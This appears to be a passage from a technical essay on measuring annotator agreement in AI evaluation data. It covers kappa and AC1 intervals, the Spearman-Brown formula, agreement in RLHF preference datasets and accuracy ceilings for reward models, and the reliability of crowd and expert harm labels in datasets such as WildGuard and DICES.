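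The interval is wide because only ten of the 100 replies received any "harmful" label. Kappa would have been 0.54 if the annotators had both said "harmful" on two of the eight replies they disagreed on, one that only the first annotator had called harmful and one that only the second had. If they had instead disagreed on the two replies they both called harmful, it would have been −0.05. In the set where harm is common, the interval is 0.73 to 0.95. Estimating the first kappa that precisely would take about 1,100 replies.

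AC1 has a much narrower interval in the rare-harm set, from 0.85 to 0.97, but it measures a different quantity. The interval also includes 0.87, the value AC1 would take if the annotators' labels were unrelated.

Even the fuller formula can underestimate kappa's variance. In Gwet's simulations it worked well with 100 items, but with 20 items its estimate was about a fifth of the real figure. It also accounts only for variation from the choice of items. Gwet (2008), in *Variance Estimation of Nominal-Scale Inter-Rater Reliability with Random Selection of Raters*, points out that all the variance formulas then in the literature ignored the choice of annotators. The interval from −0.07 to 0.65 therefore applies to the same two people judging other replies, and a different pair's kappa could fall outside it.

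Gwet shows in *Large Sample Variance of Fleiss Generalized Kappa* that the variance that packages such as SPSS compute for Fleiss's kappa is invalid for confidence intervals, because Fleiss derived it on the assumption that annotators agree only by chance. A safer method is the jackknife, which recomputes kappa with each item left out in turn and uses the spread of the results to estimate the variance.

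### The reliability of an average

Benchmarks often use the average of several ratings, which is more reliable than any one of them. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts by how much. If *r* is the reliability of a single rating, measured by the ICC, the reliability of an average of K ratings is

K*r* / (1 + (K − 1)*r*)

Under the Spearman-Brown formula, averaging three ratings raises a single-rating reliability of 0.4 to 0.67, and averaging ten raises it to 0.87. Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, tested the formula on WordSim-353, a set of 353 word pairs that 13 people had rated for similarity. A single rating had a reliability of 0.59, and the average of 13 had 0.95. They then collected 13 new ratings per pair, twice. Single ratings from the two rounds agreed with an alpha of 0.574, and the averages agreed with an alpha of 0.940. Using only two ratings per pair, the formula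 closely predicted how reliability rose as more ratings were averaged. Wong and Paritosh recommend publishing both the single-rating and the averaged reliability, because the first describes the labelling process and the second describes the labels people use. The formula applies only to averages, and they knew of no equivalent for majority votes.

The formula assumes that annotators' deviations from an item's true value are independent, so they cancel out. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) applies the formula to a panel of five automated judges. The paper also requires added judges to be interchangeable with the existing ones, and it treats the result as an upper bound because its judges come from different model families.

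Suppose real differences between replies make up 40% of the variance in harm ratings, a misreading of the guidelines shared by every annotator makes up 20%, and individual deviations make up the other 40%. The misreading affects some replies and not others, so it looks like a real difference between them. The measured reliability of one rating is 0.60, and the formula predicts 0.94 for the average of ten ratings. But real differences account for only 63% of the variance of that average, and adding more annotators from the same pool could not raise that share above 67%.

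Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, found that two groups of annotators judged coherence differently in SummEval, a set of 1,600 summaries that three experts and five crowdworkers rated separately. The reliability of the average coherence rating is 0.79 for the experts and 0.83 for the crowdworkers, so each group is internally consistent, but the correlation between the two averages is only 0.04. The experts rated in two rounds and saw one another's first scores before the second. Their alpha rose from 0.41 to 0.71 between rounds. Discussion may have corrected real mistakes, but it also means that their final deviations were not independent.

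### What "moderate" and "substantial" mean

Papers often describe a coefficient with a word, usually from the scale in Landis and Koch's *The measurement of observer agreement for categorical data* (1977), a statistical paper that illustrates its methods with one example from clinical diagnosis. Values up to 0 are "poor", up to 0.20 "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial", and above that "almost perfect". Landis and Koch acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary, as *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes, but recommended them as a useful guide.

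Labels such as "moderate" depend on the choice of coefficient. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, a study of psychiatric diagnoses, reports a kappa of 0.565 ("moderate") and an AC1 of 0.757 ("substantial") for one pair of raters on the same ratings. Vach and Gerke argue against applying the scale to AC1, which is usually higher than kappa. The labels also hide uncertainty, since the interval for the rare-harm kappa runs from "poor" to "substantial".

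Under another convention in language research, labels with an agreement coefficient of 0.8 are acceptable and those with 0.67 are tolerable. Reidsma and Carletta (2008) show in *Reliability Measurement without Limits* that neither figure guarantees usable training data. Machine learning can still work with low reliability if the disagreements look like random noise, but if they follow a pattern, a model can learn it and appear to perform better than it does.

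Comparisons between chatbots have the same weakness. Suppose that, of the 100 replies in the set where harm is common, 50 come from chatbot X and 50 from chatbot Y, and the annotators agree that 23 replies from each are harmful. The four replies that only the first annotator calls harmful all come from X, and the four that only the second calls harmful all come from Y. The first annotator then finds X harmful 54% of the time and Y 46%, and the second finds the reverse. Their kappa is 0.84, which is rated "almost perfect", yet they disagree about which chatbot is safer. In the rare-harm set, kappa is only 0.29, but both annotators put the chatbot's harm rate at 6%. If both put another chatbot's rate at 30%, their disagreements over individual replies would cast little doubt on the conclusion that it was worse.

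SummEval's crowdworker ratings are highly reliable but fail in a similar way. Narayanan found that differences between the 16 systems explain only about 1% of the variance in the crowdworkers' average ratings, which is no more than chance would produce. For the experts, they explain 18% to 34%. The crowdworkers' ratings reliably reflect something about the source articles, but they are no use for ranking the systems.

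## Agreement in preference data

Developers usually train a chatbot on people's preferences through a second model, which learns to predict which of two responses a person would choose. This is the core of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Most preference datasets hold one person's choice per pair, so K is 1 and nobody can calculate agreement from the data. Researchers learn about agreement from separate checks and from a few datasets with several labels per pair.

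### From choices to rewards

The second model is a reward model, which gives every response a score. In the standard version, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, the chance that a person prefers response A to response B depends only on *d*, the score of A minus the score of B:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*))

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% predicted chance of being chosen. If one scores 1 point higher, its chance is 73%, and if it scores 2 points higher, its chance is 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. The developer then trains the chatbot to write responses that score highly.

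A preference dataset can hold far more pairs than independent judgments. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, describes an influential early case. The researchers hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs, all from one person. When the researchers shuffled such pairs together as separate data points, the reward model overfitted after a single pass over the data, so they kept each prompt's pairs together.

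Reward model benchmarks test models on preference data. Each item has a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. A model's accuracy is the share of items on which it scores the chosen response higher, so guessing gives 50%.

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses four public preference datasets with several labels per pair, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2. MultiPref has 10,461 pairs, each labeled by two experts and two crowdworkers drawn from a pool of 227 people. *ResponseRank* (2025) randomly keeps one of each pair's four labels to imitate typical RLHF data. The PRISM dataset has 1,500 participants from 75 countries, but only one person judges each conversation.

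### Agreement rates, early and recent

The best-known agreement figures date from 2020 to 2022. Ouyang and colleagues report that the annotators who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, while a separate group that had not taken the screening test agreed 77.3% of the time. For comparison, they cite agreement of 73%, plus or minus four points, between researchers in Stiennon and colleagues' work on summarisation (2020).

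Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) reports lower agreement. Crowdworkers chatted with a model and chose between two responses at each turn. In conversations meant to provoke harm, they chose the more harmful one. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers about 63% of the time, which the paper calls poor. Roughly 20 crowdworkers had supplied about 80% of the data when the researchers chose whom to keep. The researchers selected people for the quality of their conversations and did not filter on agreement, though they left out every pair on which the crowdworker had expressed only the weakest preference.

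With two equally common answers, chance agreement is 50%, so 73% corresponds to a kappa of 0.46 and 63% to a kappa of 0.26.

Recent datasets show similar agreement, although their annotators are often experts. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts from a pool of 16 compared each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time. Kappa ranged from 0.35 on the arts to 0.50 on law and regulation. In *HREF* (2024), a benchmark of instruction following with four annotators per pair, people agreed with the other annotators 67.0% of the time, and the best automated method agreed with them 67.4%.

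Higher agreement figures can reflect a small sample or discussion among annotators. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) reports about 80% agreement from a double-blind check of 5% of its 1,331 pairs. With about 67 pairs, the 95% interval is roughly 69% to 88%. In *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), three PhD annotators ranked the reports for each task and at first agreed 63% of the time. After discussion they agreed about 85% of the time, and the researchers discarded the cases that remained unresolved. The initial 63% is a better estimate of how often three new annotators would agree.

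### A ceiling on measured accuracy

Disagreement between annotators limits how well any model can match them, as it does with the physicians in HealthBench. The agreement rate gives only a range for that limit.

Take one pair and ignore ties. Let *m* be the share of annotators who prefer the more popular response, so *m* is at least 1/2. Two random annotators agree if both choose the popular response or both choose the other one, which has probability

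*a* = *m*² + (1 − *m*)²

The best possible predictor always picks the popular response and is right with probability *m*. Solving for *m* gives

*m* = (1 + √(2*a* − 1)) / 2

A dataset mixes pairs with different values of *m*. Its agreement rate is the average of *a*, and the best possible accuracy is the average of *m*. The curve of *m* against *a* flattens as it rises from *m* = 1/2 at *a* = 1/2 to *m* = 1 at *a* = 1. The straight line between those points is *m* = *a*, so the average of *m* is at least the agreement rate and at most the curve's height at that rate. If two annotators agree on 73% of pairs, the best possible accuracy is between 73% and (1 + √0.46) / 2, or about 84%.

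| | Pairs are unanimous or coin flips | All pairs equally contested |
|---|---|---|
| How opinion divides | 46% of pairs unanimous, 54% split 50–50 | Every pair split 84–16 |
| Agreement between two annotators | 73% | 73% |
| Best accuracy at predicting one annotator | 73% | 84% |
| Best accuracy at predicting a majority of three | 73% | 93% |
| Pairs with three matching ratings out of three | 60% | 60% |
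| Pairs with a 2–2 split among four ratings | 20% | 11% |

A fourth rating helps to locate the ceiling, because 2–2 splits are nearly twice as common when the contested pairs are coin flips than at the other extreme. Three ratings are not enough, since both extremes produce the same share of unanimous triples.

InstructGPT's reward model predicted the choices of annotators whose data it had trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of a held-out group with 69.6%. With 72.6% agreement between annotators, the ceiling on accuracy is between 73% and 84%, so the model may have been almost at the ceiling or about 11 points below it. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* treats the 71.4% agreement between its experts as a practical upper bound and concludes that its own model, at 65.7%, has closed most of the gap. The ceiling is that low only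 if the experts either all agree or split evenly on every pair. It could be as high as 83% for predicting one expert's choices, and higher for predicting a majority vote.

The ceiling applies to a predictor that doesn't know who is choosing. A model with information about the individual annotator could exceed it.

Contested pairs also make small gaps on a leaderboard hard to interpret. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 pairs with one label each, and 540 of those labels are coin flips. Two equally good reward models that choose independently on these 540 pairs will differ on about 270 of them, and which model is marked right on each is random. This alone gives the gap between their scores a standard deviation of 1.6 points, so a gap of 3 points is unremarkable. Real differences also shrink, because they show up only on the other 460 pairs. A model that is 6.5 points better on those pairs scores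 only 3 points higher overall.

Many comparisons use far fewer than 1,000 pairs. *DualEval* (2026) tests two reward models against human choices, leaving out ties. On 195 coding pairs they score 73.9% and 57.3%, a gap too large to attribute to chance. On 200 miscellaneous pairs they score 71.5% and 65.5%, a gap of only 12 pairs.

Changing the annotators can also change scores. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, ranked the six chatbots in MultiPref by the experts' labels and again by the crowdworkers'. The order was identical, but the chatbots' win rates shifted with a standard deviation of 1.9 points. Jha calculates from this that two chatbots less than about 4.3 points apart have at least a 5% chance of swapping ranks. The probability that at least one chatbot changes rank is 28% on a leaderboard of six and 86% on a leaderboard of ten. These figures assume evenly spaced chatbots and independent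 shifts, and six chatbots is a small sample for estimating the shifts.

Jha attributes the shifts to the choice between experts and crowdworkers, but the data do not establish this. On the 2,885 pairs where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers did too, the groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. If all the annotators came from one population in which 80% preferred the same response in each pair, two matching annotators would still contradict two other matching annotators about 11% of the time. In MultiPref, the two experts on a pair disagreed with each other 50.1% of the time, counting a tie as a third answer, so individual differences could account for much of the shift. The warning about close scores holds either way, because a new group of annotators always brings new individuals.

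### Why annotators disagree

More ratings would remove disagreements if they were careless mistakes. Zhang and colleagues looked for the causes of disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. In HelpSteer2, three to five people score each response for helpfulness from 1 to 5, and the researchers measured each person's preference as the difference between their scores for the two responses. They called a pair diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better, leaving out pairs on which everybody reported a tie or a slight preference. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs diverge and weighted kappa was 0.27. In HelpSteer2, 24% diverge and weighted kappa was 0.39.

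They developed a list of ten causes by reading 100 diverging pairs from each dataset. A pair can have more than one cause.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
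| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| One response refuses, the other complies | 5% | 4% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |

Most of these causes are matters of preference, such as whether an answer should be short or detailed, so a more careful annotator would not necessarily choose differently. Refusals matter most for safety. Two responses may both decline a loaded question about an ethnic group, one by correcting its premise and the other by commenting on privilege in general, and annotators differ over which is better. On a prompt about "acceptable" ways to physically discipline a pet, one response rejects the idea and the other lists some methods.

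The list of causes itself rests on thin human ground truth. Three of the authors independently coded 50 further pairs from each dataset, and their kappa was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2 when a match required the same full set of causes. Even with 100 pairs behind it, a figure of 20% has a 95% interval of about 13% to 29%. The authors also inferred the causes from the responses, and the original annotators may have disagreed for other reasons. Taste and ambiguity probably do cause more disagreement than errors, but the ranking of individual causes is less certain.

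Zhang and colleagues then tested whether reward models' scores reflect the disagreement. Ideally, a model would give two responses similar scores when people are divided about them. One model, trained on averaged HelpSteer2 scores, predicted an average gap of 1.57 points where annotators agreed on a winner, 0.86 where most called a tie, and 1.22 where they diverged. Where annotators had strong preferences in both directions, the gap was 1.34. The researchers describe the model as treating divided pairs like agreed ones, which is somewhat too strong because 1.22 is about halfway between the figures for agreement and ties. Their other test, which used the size of the gap to pick out pairs with strongly diverging preferences, gave a clearer result. Standard reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5.

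Training on every individual label did not fix this, because a standard reward model still outputs only one number per response. The researchers therefore built reward models that predict both the average opinion and its spread. These scored 0.62 on MultiPref and up to 0.65 on HelpSteer2, which is an improvement but still far from reliable detection. Their accuracy at predicting preferences was about the same.

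Automated judges also pick winners when annotators diverge. On MultiPref, one judge named a winner in 73% of the pairs on which annotators agreed and in 74% of those on which they diverged. When annotators diverged over whether to comply or refuse, it chose the response that complied 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time. The researchers also examined the 50 prompts in the WildBench benchmark that their model rated most divisive. In 21 of them, some responses complied and others refused, and WildBench's judge always chose compliance. A developer would therefore lose points for making a chatbot refuse whenever any reasonable person would want it to.

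### Whether people agree with themselves

Two people may disagree because they want different things, or because neither has a settled view. Asking the same person the same question twice can separate these explanations. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for accidental repeats in PRISM, where people score responses, and PluriHarms, where 100 people score prompts for harm.

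Their method converts each prompt into a list of numbers and measures the similarity between two lists, where 1 means identical. They kept pairs of prompts that the same annotator had judged and whose similarity was at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the annotator's two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (35.7%) in PluriHarms. The median annotator was inconsistent on 56.4% of their pairs in PRISM and 36.7% in PluriHarms.

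The paper compares ratings of similar prompts, so some of the inconsistencies may reflect differences in what was rated. According to its appendix, 135 of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM had the same prompt, but only 65 also had the same response. In the other 71, the person may have liked one response better than the other. Forty-four pairs had the same prompt, response and model. Among these, one person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. But the paper doesn't report how many identical repeats received consistent scores, so the 44 pairs don't show how often people were inconsistent. The preceding conversation may also have made the same response more or less suitable.

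The appendix also gives a conflicting count for PRISM at the same threshold, 24,138 inconsistent pairs out of 43,933 (54.9%). The larger count may include many different responses to one prompt. Until somebody reconciles the two figures, neither is a sound estimate of how often people contradict themselves.

In PluriHarms, the 673 observations come from only seven pairs of prompts. One researcher judged three of the pairs equivalent. The other four differ in substance. For example, one prompt asks how a school records and shares grades, while its partner asks what personal details the school keeps about pupils. Their average harm scores were 28 and 51, and some gap is reasonable because the prompts ask about different things.

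On the three equivalent pairs, 71% of annotators gave scores within 15 points of each other, 12% differed by 16 to 30 points, and 17% differed by more. The share above 15 points was therefore about 29%, compared with the headline figure of 36%. Even these pairs may not be equivalent. Two differently worded requests for dangerous instructions about a nuclear reactor received average scores of 80 and 65, and one person scored them 100 and 0. The gap in averages suggests that annotators as a group saw a difference that the researcher did not.

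A small experiment in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) avoids the problem by having some participants judge the same pairs twice. People compared pairs of responses to their own past queries, where one response drew on stored information about them. Ten participants returned three days later and judged 75 of the same pairs without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response in 51 cases, or 68%. They repeated their choice 74% of the time when they had first called a response much better, and 59% of the time when they had called it slightly better.

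The 68% repeat rate comes from only ten people, so the true rate could easily be ten points higher or lower. Still, it supports the broader claim of Ghafouri and colleagues better than their own headline rates do, because neither the prompt nor the responses had changed. It is also close to the agreement between different people in the InstructGPT project, although the tasks differ. Some of the disagreement between annotators must therefore come from individuals who would not repeat their own choices. If people repeat their choices 68% of the time, the ceiling formula implies that even a reward model tailored perfectly to each person could predict only between 68% and 80% of them. That range is rough because a change from a preference to a tie also counted as a failure to repeat.

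Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts in PluriHarms, and that the more consistent half gave harm scores 13 points higher on average. For this analysis they measured inconsistency differently, by comparing how widely a person's scores varied within one theme, such as privacy, with how widely they varied across random prompts. A person who carefully distinguishes mild from severe prompts on a theme would also give widely varying scores. The choice of annotators therefore changes the verdicts, but the people removed may not have been the unreliable ones.

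### Scoring one response or choosing between two

Developers often prefer pairwise choices to scores because they expect people to find choosing easier and agree more often. *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) tested this with 720 pairs of responses from Anthropic's data, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. The 33 annotators, from a graduate computer science course, scored each response from 1 to 5 and, at a separate time, chose between the two responses in each pair. Two people judged each item.

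| | Separate scores | Pairwise choice |
|---|---|---|
| Two annotators prefer the same response, or both have no preference | 54% | 59% |
| Kappa for the preference | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Weighted kappa for the full scale | 0.48 | 0.43 |

Neither scores nor direct choices were clearly more reliable. The preference implied by a person's two scores matched that person's direct choice only 60% of the time, about as often as two different people made the same direct choice. Most mismatches involved a tie in one format, and counting "no preference" as a match for any answer raises the match rate to 88%.

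Annotators also disagreed on different items in the two formats. Dsouza and Kovatchev called an item ambiguous if its annotators' answers were at least three points apart. The two formats' sets of ambiguous items had an overlap of only 0.25, where 1 would mean identical sets. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that the formats may measure different things and that ambiguity depends more on the task than on the item.

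The study can't establish this without a control group that repeated the same format. People who make the same choice only about two-thirds of the time when asked again would show much of this mismatch even if the format didn't change. The list of disputed items would also vary, because with two annotators per item, one changed mind can add or remove an item. Even so, the pairwise format brought no clear gain in agreement, and researchers should not assume that labels from one format can replace labels from the other.

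### What a single winner leaves out

A choice between two responses records which is better, but not whether the other was also acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that pooling such choices hides answers that most people would accept. One of their examples is the question of when Malaysia became independent. The Federation of Malaya gained independence in 1957 and joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia in 1963. Either date can be reasonable, but a process that keeps only one winner discards the other.

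To test the idea, Chua and colleagues asked 20 Malaysian participants to mark responses as acceptable or not, with no limit on how many they could accept. The study covers 107 prompts about contested local topics. Three participants judged three responses to each prompt. On 85 prompts (79%), at least two responses were each accepted by two or more participants. The researchers use the term "hidden consensus" for the accepted responses that a single-winner rule would discard.

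That percentage is what independent approval would produce. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 responses they judged, or 65%. If each acceptance were independent and had that probability, a response would win at least two of three approvals 72% of the time, and at least two of a prompt's three responses would reach that threshold on 80% of prompts. Two or more responses were accepted unanimously on 21% of prompts, close to the 18% that independence predicts. These figures show that participants were fairly easy to please, but they are not evidence of shared support for particular alternatives.

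The paper also reports that picking a single winner changes which response seems most popular. Responses in position A won most often, on 57 prompts, although those in position B received more approvals in total. But 44 of the 107 prompts had no unique winner, so the rule for breaking ties may have produced much of A's lead.

Regardless of these numbers, when a person must choose between two good answers, the label looks the same as when one answer is good and the other terrible. A reward model can in principle give both good answers high scores, especially if different people choose differently, so RLHF is less severe than the paper's single-winner rule. But a reward model trained only on choices learns differences between scores, and the data don't determine how high a score must be for a response to be acceptable. Asking annotators to mark each response as acceptable or not, as Chua and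 colleagues did, would supply that threshold.

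## Harm labels from crowds and from experts

A harm label records whether a single prompt or response is acceptable, rather than which of two responses is better. Safety classifiers and refusal tests both depend on these labels. A safety classifier, or guard model, flags harmful user requests and chatbot replies. A refusal test measures whether a chatbot declines harmful requests and answers harmless ones, including some that only sound dangerous, such as "How to kill a Python process?"

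### How developers make the labels

*WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) labels each exchange for whether the request is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the reply is a refusal. A chatbot that refuses the Python question has given a harmless reply to a harmless request, so only the refusal label shows the mistake. Some users of the data merge the three labels into a single "safe" or "unsafe". *CourtGuard* (2026), which includes an audit of safety labels, attributes many apparent errors in WildGuard to this merging. For instance, some replies open with a refusal and then give the harmful help.

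WildGuard's training set has 86,759 examples, and language models wrote most of the prompts and supplied most of the labels. The researchers collected human labels for 500 examples to check GPT-4's labels. GPT-4 matched the human majority 92% of the time on whether a request was harmful and 95% of the time on whether a reply was a refusal, but only 82% of the time on whether a reply was harmful.

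People labelled the whole test set of 1,725 exchanges. Three annotators answered each question, and the majority answer became the label. The researchers dropped items on which all three annotators gave different answers, which was possible because "unsure" was an option. They then ran GPT-4 on the test set and rechecked the items where it contradicted the majority. Since nobody rechecked the other items, every correction moved a label towards GPT-4's answer. The paper then compares GPT-4 with other classifiers on the same test set. How much the corrections favour GPT-4 in this comparison depends on how many labels changed. Rechecking a random sample of the other items as well would have shown roughly how many errors GPT-4 shared with the annotators.

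Developers also influence the labels by choosing who gives them. For *HarmThoughts* (2026), a benchmark of harmful steps in models' written reasoning, 12 candidates took a test of how well they applied the researchers' categories, and the eight who scored above 60% became annotators. Fleiss's kappa was 0.74 in one group of four annotators and 0.80 in the other. This agreement shows that people can learn the categories, but it is little evidence that untrained readers would see the same harms. For GuardZoo, the dataset in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026), the researchers reviewed a pilot batch of 200 conversations themselves and sent back work with many errors, so the 20 to 30 professional annotators learned to judge as the researchers did.

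Both *AEGIS* (2024) and its successor, *Aegis2.0* (2025), used a team that averaged twelve annotators. They joined voluntarily, based partly on their willingness to read toxic material. People who find such material most upsetting probably didn't join, and they might have drawn the line between safe and unsafe differently.

### Agreement in five datasets

Other developers have published enough detail to compare. In *BeaverTails* (2023), crowdworkers check question-and-answer pairs against 14 categories of harm and then decide whether each pair is safe. *BingoGuard* (2025) grades replies by how severe the harm is. *Paved with True Intents* (Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues, 2026) introduces AIMS, a set of difficult prompts for which annotators also wrote down what the user was trying to achieve. Where the table gives R as "or more", the figure is the minimum that K implies.

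| Dataset | Items (N) | Ratings per item (K) | Annotators (R) | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rao and colleagues, WildGuard test set | 1,725 | 3 | 3 or more | Fleiss's kappa 0.55 (request), 0.50 (reply), 0.72 (refusal) |
| *BeaverTails*, larger version | 99,734 | 3.34 on average | 4 or more | 82% of labels match |
| *BingoGuard*, test set | 988 | 3 | 3 | Fleiss's kappa 0.53, ordinal alpha 0.67 |
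| Ferrao and colleagues, AIMS | 1,275 | 1 for most items | 6 | Cohen's kappa 0.55 |
| Aroyo and colleagues, DICES-350 | 350 | 104 | 104 | Alpha 0.20 |

The mix of items affects all these coefficients, so they can't be used to rank the annotators, but some differences are still informative. WildGuard's annotators agreed more about refusals than about harm, probably because whether a reply complied is close to a matter of fact. In BingoGuard, alpha is higher than Fleiss's kappa because ordinal alpha counts neighbouring severity levels as partial agreement.

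BeaverTails' 82% agreement would be a kappa of about 0.63 if half the pairs were harmful. When crowdworkers on the same project chose the less harmful of two answers, they agreed only 61% of the time. Many of those choices must have been between two answers that were both harmless or both clearly harmful. The smaller version of BeaverTails has only one annotator for each of its 30,207 pairs.

The six AIMS annotators were university students who had taken courses in language processing. Most prompts had only one annotator, and the kappa of 0.55 comes from the 225 prompts that at least two people labelled. Ferrao and colleagues took the prompts from WildGuard's training data and chose those on which a set of trained classifiers was least certain. The students disagreed with the original labels, which came mostly from machines, on 27.5% of the prompts. Most of that disagreement would also be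 expected between annotators. If about half the labels are "harmful", a kappa of 0.55 means that two students would disagree on about 22% of prompts. Replacing the original labels with the students' raised a classifier's average F1 on outside data from 0.800 to 0.811, which also suggests that the students' labels are only modestly better.

Agent benchmarks require harder judgments. For *ATBench* (2026), three graduate students with a background in agent safety classified 50 records of agents behaving unsafely. Individual students matched the benchmark's label for the resulting harm on 80% to 88% of the records, but matched its label for how the agent had failed on only 60% to 72%. Each figure compares one student with the benchmark, so the students may have agreed with one another more or less often.

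### DICES and the verdict of a small panel

Three ratings can show that raters disagree, but not how opinion divides overall. DICES-350 has 104 ratings per conversation, which is enough to show that division. Most of the conversations are provocative. About 22% concern race and 14% politics. In-house experts rated just over 40% of the conversations as benign and the rest as debatable, moderate or extreme, split roughly equally.

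Of the 36,400 verdicts, just over 60% were "safe", 33% were "unsafe" and 6% were "unsure". *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) measured agreement on 300 of the conversations by repeatedly drawing three ratings for each, and found an average alpha of 0.20. The rule for combining answers may partly explain the low agreement. A single "Yes" to one of the 16 safety questions makes a verdict "unsafe", so an annotator who wrongly answered "Yes" to 2% of questions, at random, would rate 28% of safe conversations "unsafe".

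Aroyo and colleagues left the ideal number of annotators per conversation to future work, but these figures are enough to estimate how often a small panel would contradict the full pool. Suppose the share of people who would call a conversation unsafe varies between conversations according to a beta distribution, a standard model for proportions. The average of 0.33 and the inter-rater alpha of 0.20 determine its shape. A random panel of three would then reverse the full pool's majority verdict on about 20% of conversations, and a panel of five on about 17%. The real distribution may have a different shape, but drawing panels from the released ratings and counting the reversals would avoid this assumption.

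In an earlier study, *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data*, Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2023) collected 40 ratings for each of 990 conversations. About a quarter of the conversations received between 15 and 25 votes each for "safe" and "unsafe", which supports the idea that many conversations are close calls. Counting the possible panels gives the chance that a small panel reverses the verdict of all 40.

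| How the 40 annotators voted | Panel of three reverses the verdict | Panel of five reverses the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 25 to 15 | 31% | 26% |
| 21 to 19 | 46% | 45% |

A panel of three would therefore be wrong about at least 8% of all conversations, counting only its errors on the quarter where the vote is close. Adding two people hardly reduces these errors, and even the full 40 would give an unreliable verdict if they split 21 to 19.

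The same study also checked whether annotators gave consistent answers over time. The researchers repeated it after four months, and 19 annotators took part both times. Eleven of them contradicted their earlier answers at least ten times, and one did so 3,199 times. An average annotator answered about 10,300 questions in each round, so ten contradictions would be very few, while 3,199 would be nearly a third of the answers even if every question had been repeated.

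### Where the crowd and the experts part

A single trust-and-safety expert labeled each DICES-350 conversation, and a group of five experts then verified the label. These labels disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34% of conversations. Only the experts called 30% unsafe, and only the crowd called the other 4% unsafe. Counting a conversation as unsafe with fewer than half the crowd's votes would make the crowd's labels match the experts' on some of the 30%, but would also flag some conversations that both groups now call safe.

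The gap between experts and crowds can be narrower. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on German TikTok, asked one expert to relabel 120 items without seeing the crowd's answers. The expert agreed with the crowd's majority on 88% of them (kappa 0.73), and on 96% of the items where the crowd was unanimous. Kappa averaged 0.65 between the expert and a single crowdworker, and 0.47 between two crowdworkers. The expert in that study answered the same two questions as the crowd, and all six crowdworkers had passed a qualification round. In DICES, the experts' ordinary job includes writing the guidelines that annotators follow, so they may have applied a detailed policy that the crowd never saw.

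Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, looked for the reasons behind individual verdicts in DICES-350. They fitted a short set of rules to each annotator's labels and compared these rules with ones fitted to the experts' labels. Some annotators apparently called a conversation unsafe because the user had said something harmful, although their task was to judge the chatbot's last reply. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject without refusing, or when it asked a friendly follow-up question about a harmful topic.

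In the examples of all three patterns, the annotator said "unsafe" and the expert label was "safe". The patterns therefore can't explain the main gap, which is that the crowd called fewer conversations unsafe than the experts did. If everyone had judged only the reply, the crowd would probably have called even fewer unsafe, and the gap might have been wider.

### Annotators' backgrounds

The DICES researchers recruited annotators for balance across age and ethnicity. The final pool of 104 has 57 women and 47 men. Of these, 25 are white, 23 Black, 22 Latine, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial. Nearly half belong to Generation Z.

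*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) examines how annotators' backgrounds relate to their verdicts in DICES, using multilevel models, which estimate the effects of several characteristics at once. Neither ethnicity nor gender alone had a clear effect on how often annotators said "unsafe", but the combination mattered more. Among Asian annotators, women reported fewer safety risks than men, while among white and South Asian annotators, women reported more. Older annotators said "unsafe" less often, though the effect of age also differed between ethnic groups.

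A pool balanced separately on gender and ethnicity could miss such patterns. But each combination of gender and ethnicity contains few people. DICES-350 has only 21 Asian annotators, so replacing a few strict or lenient ones could change a comparison of Asian women with Asian men.

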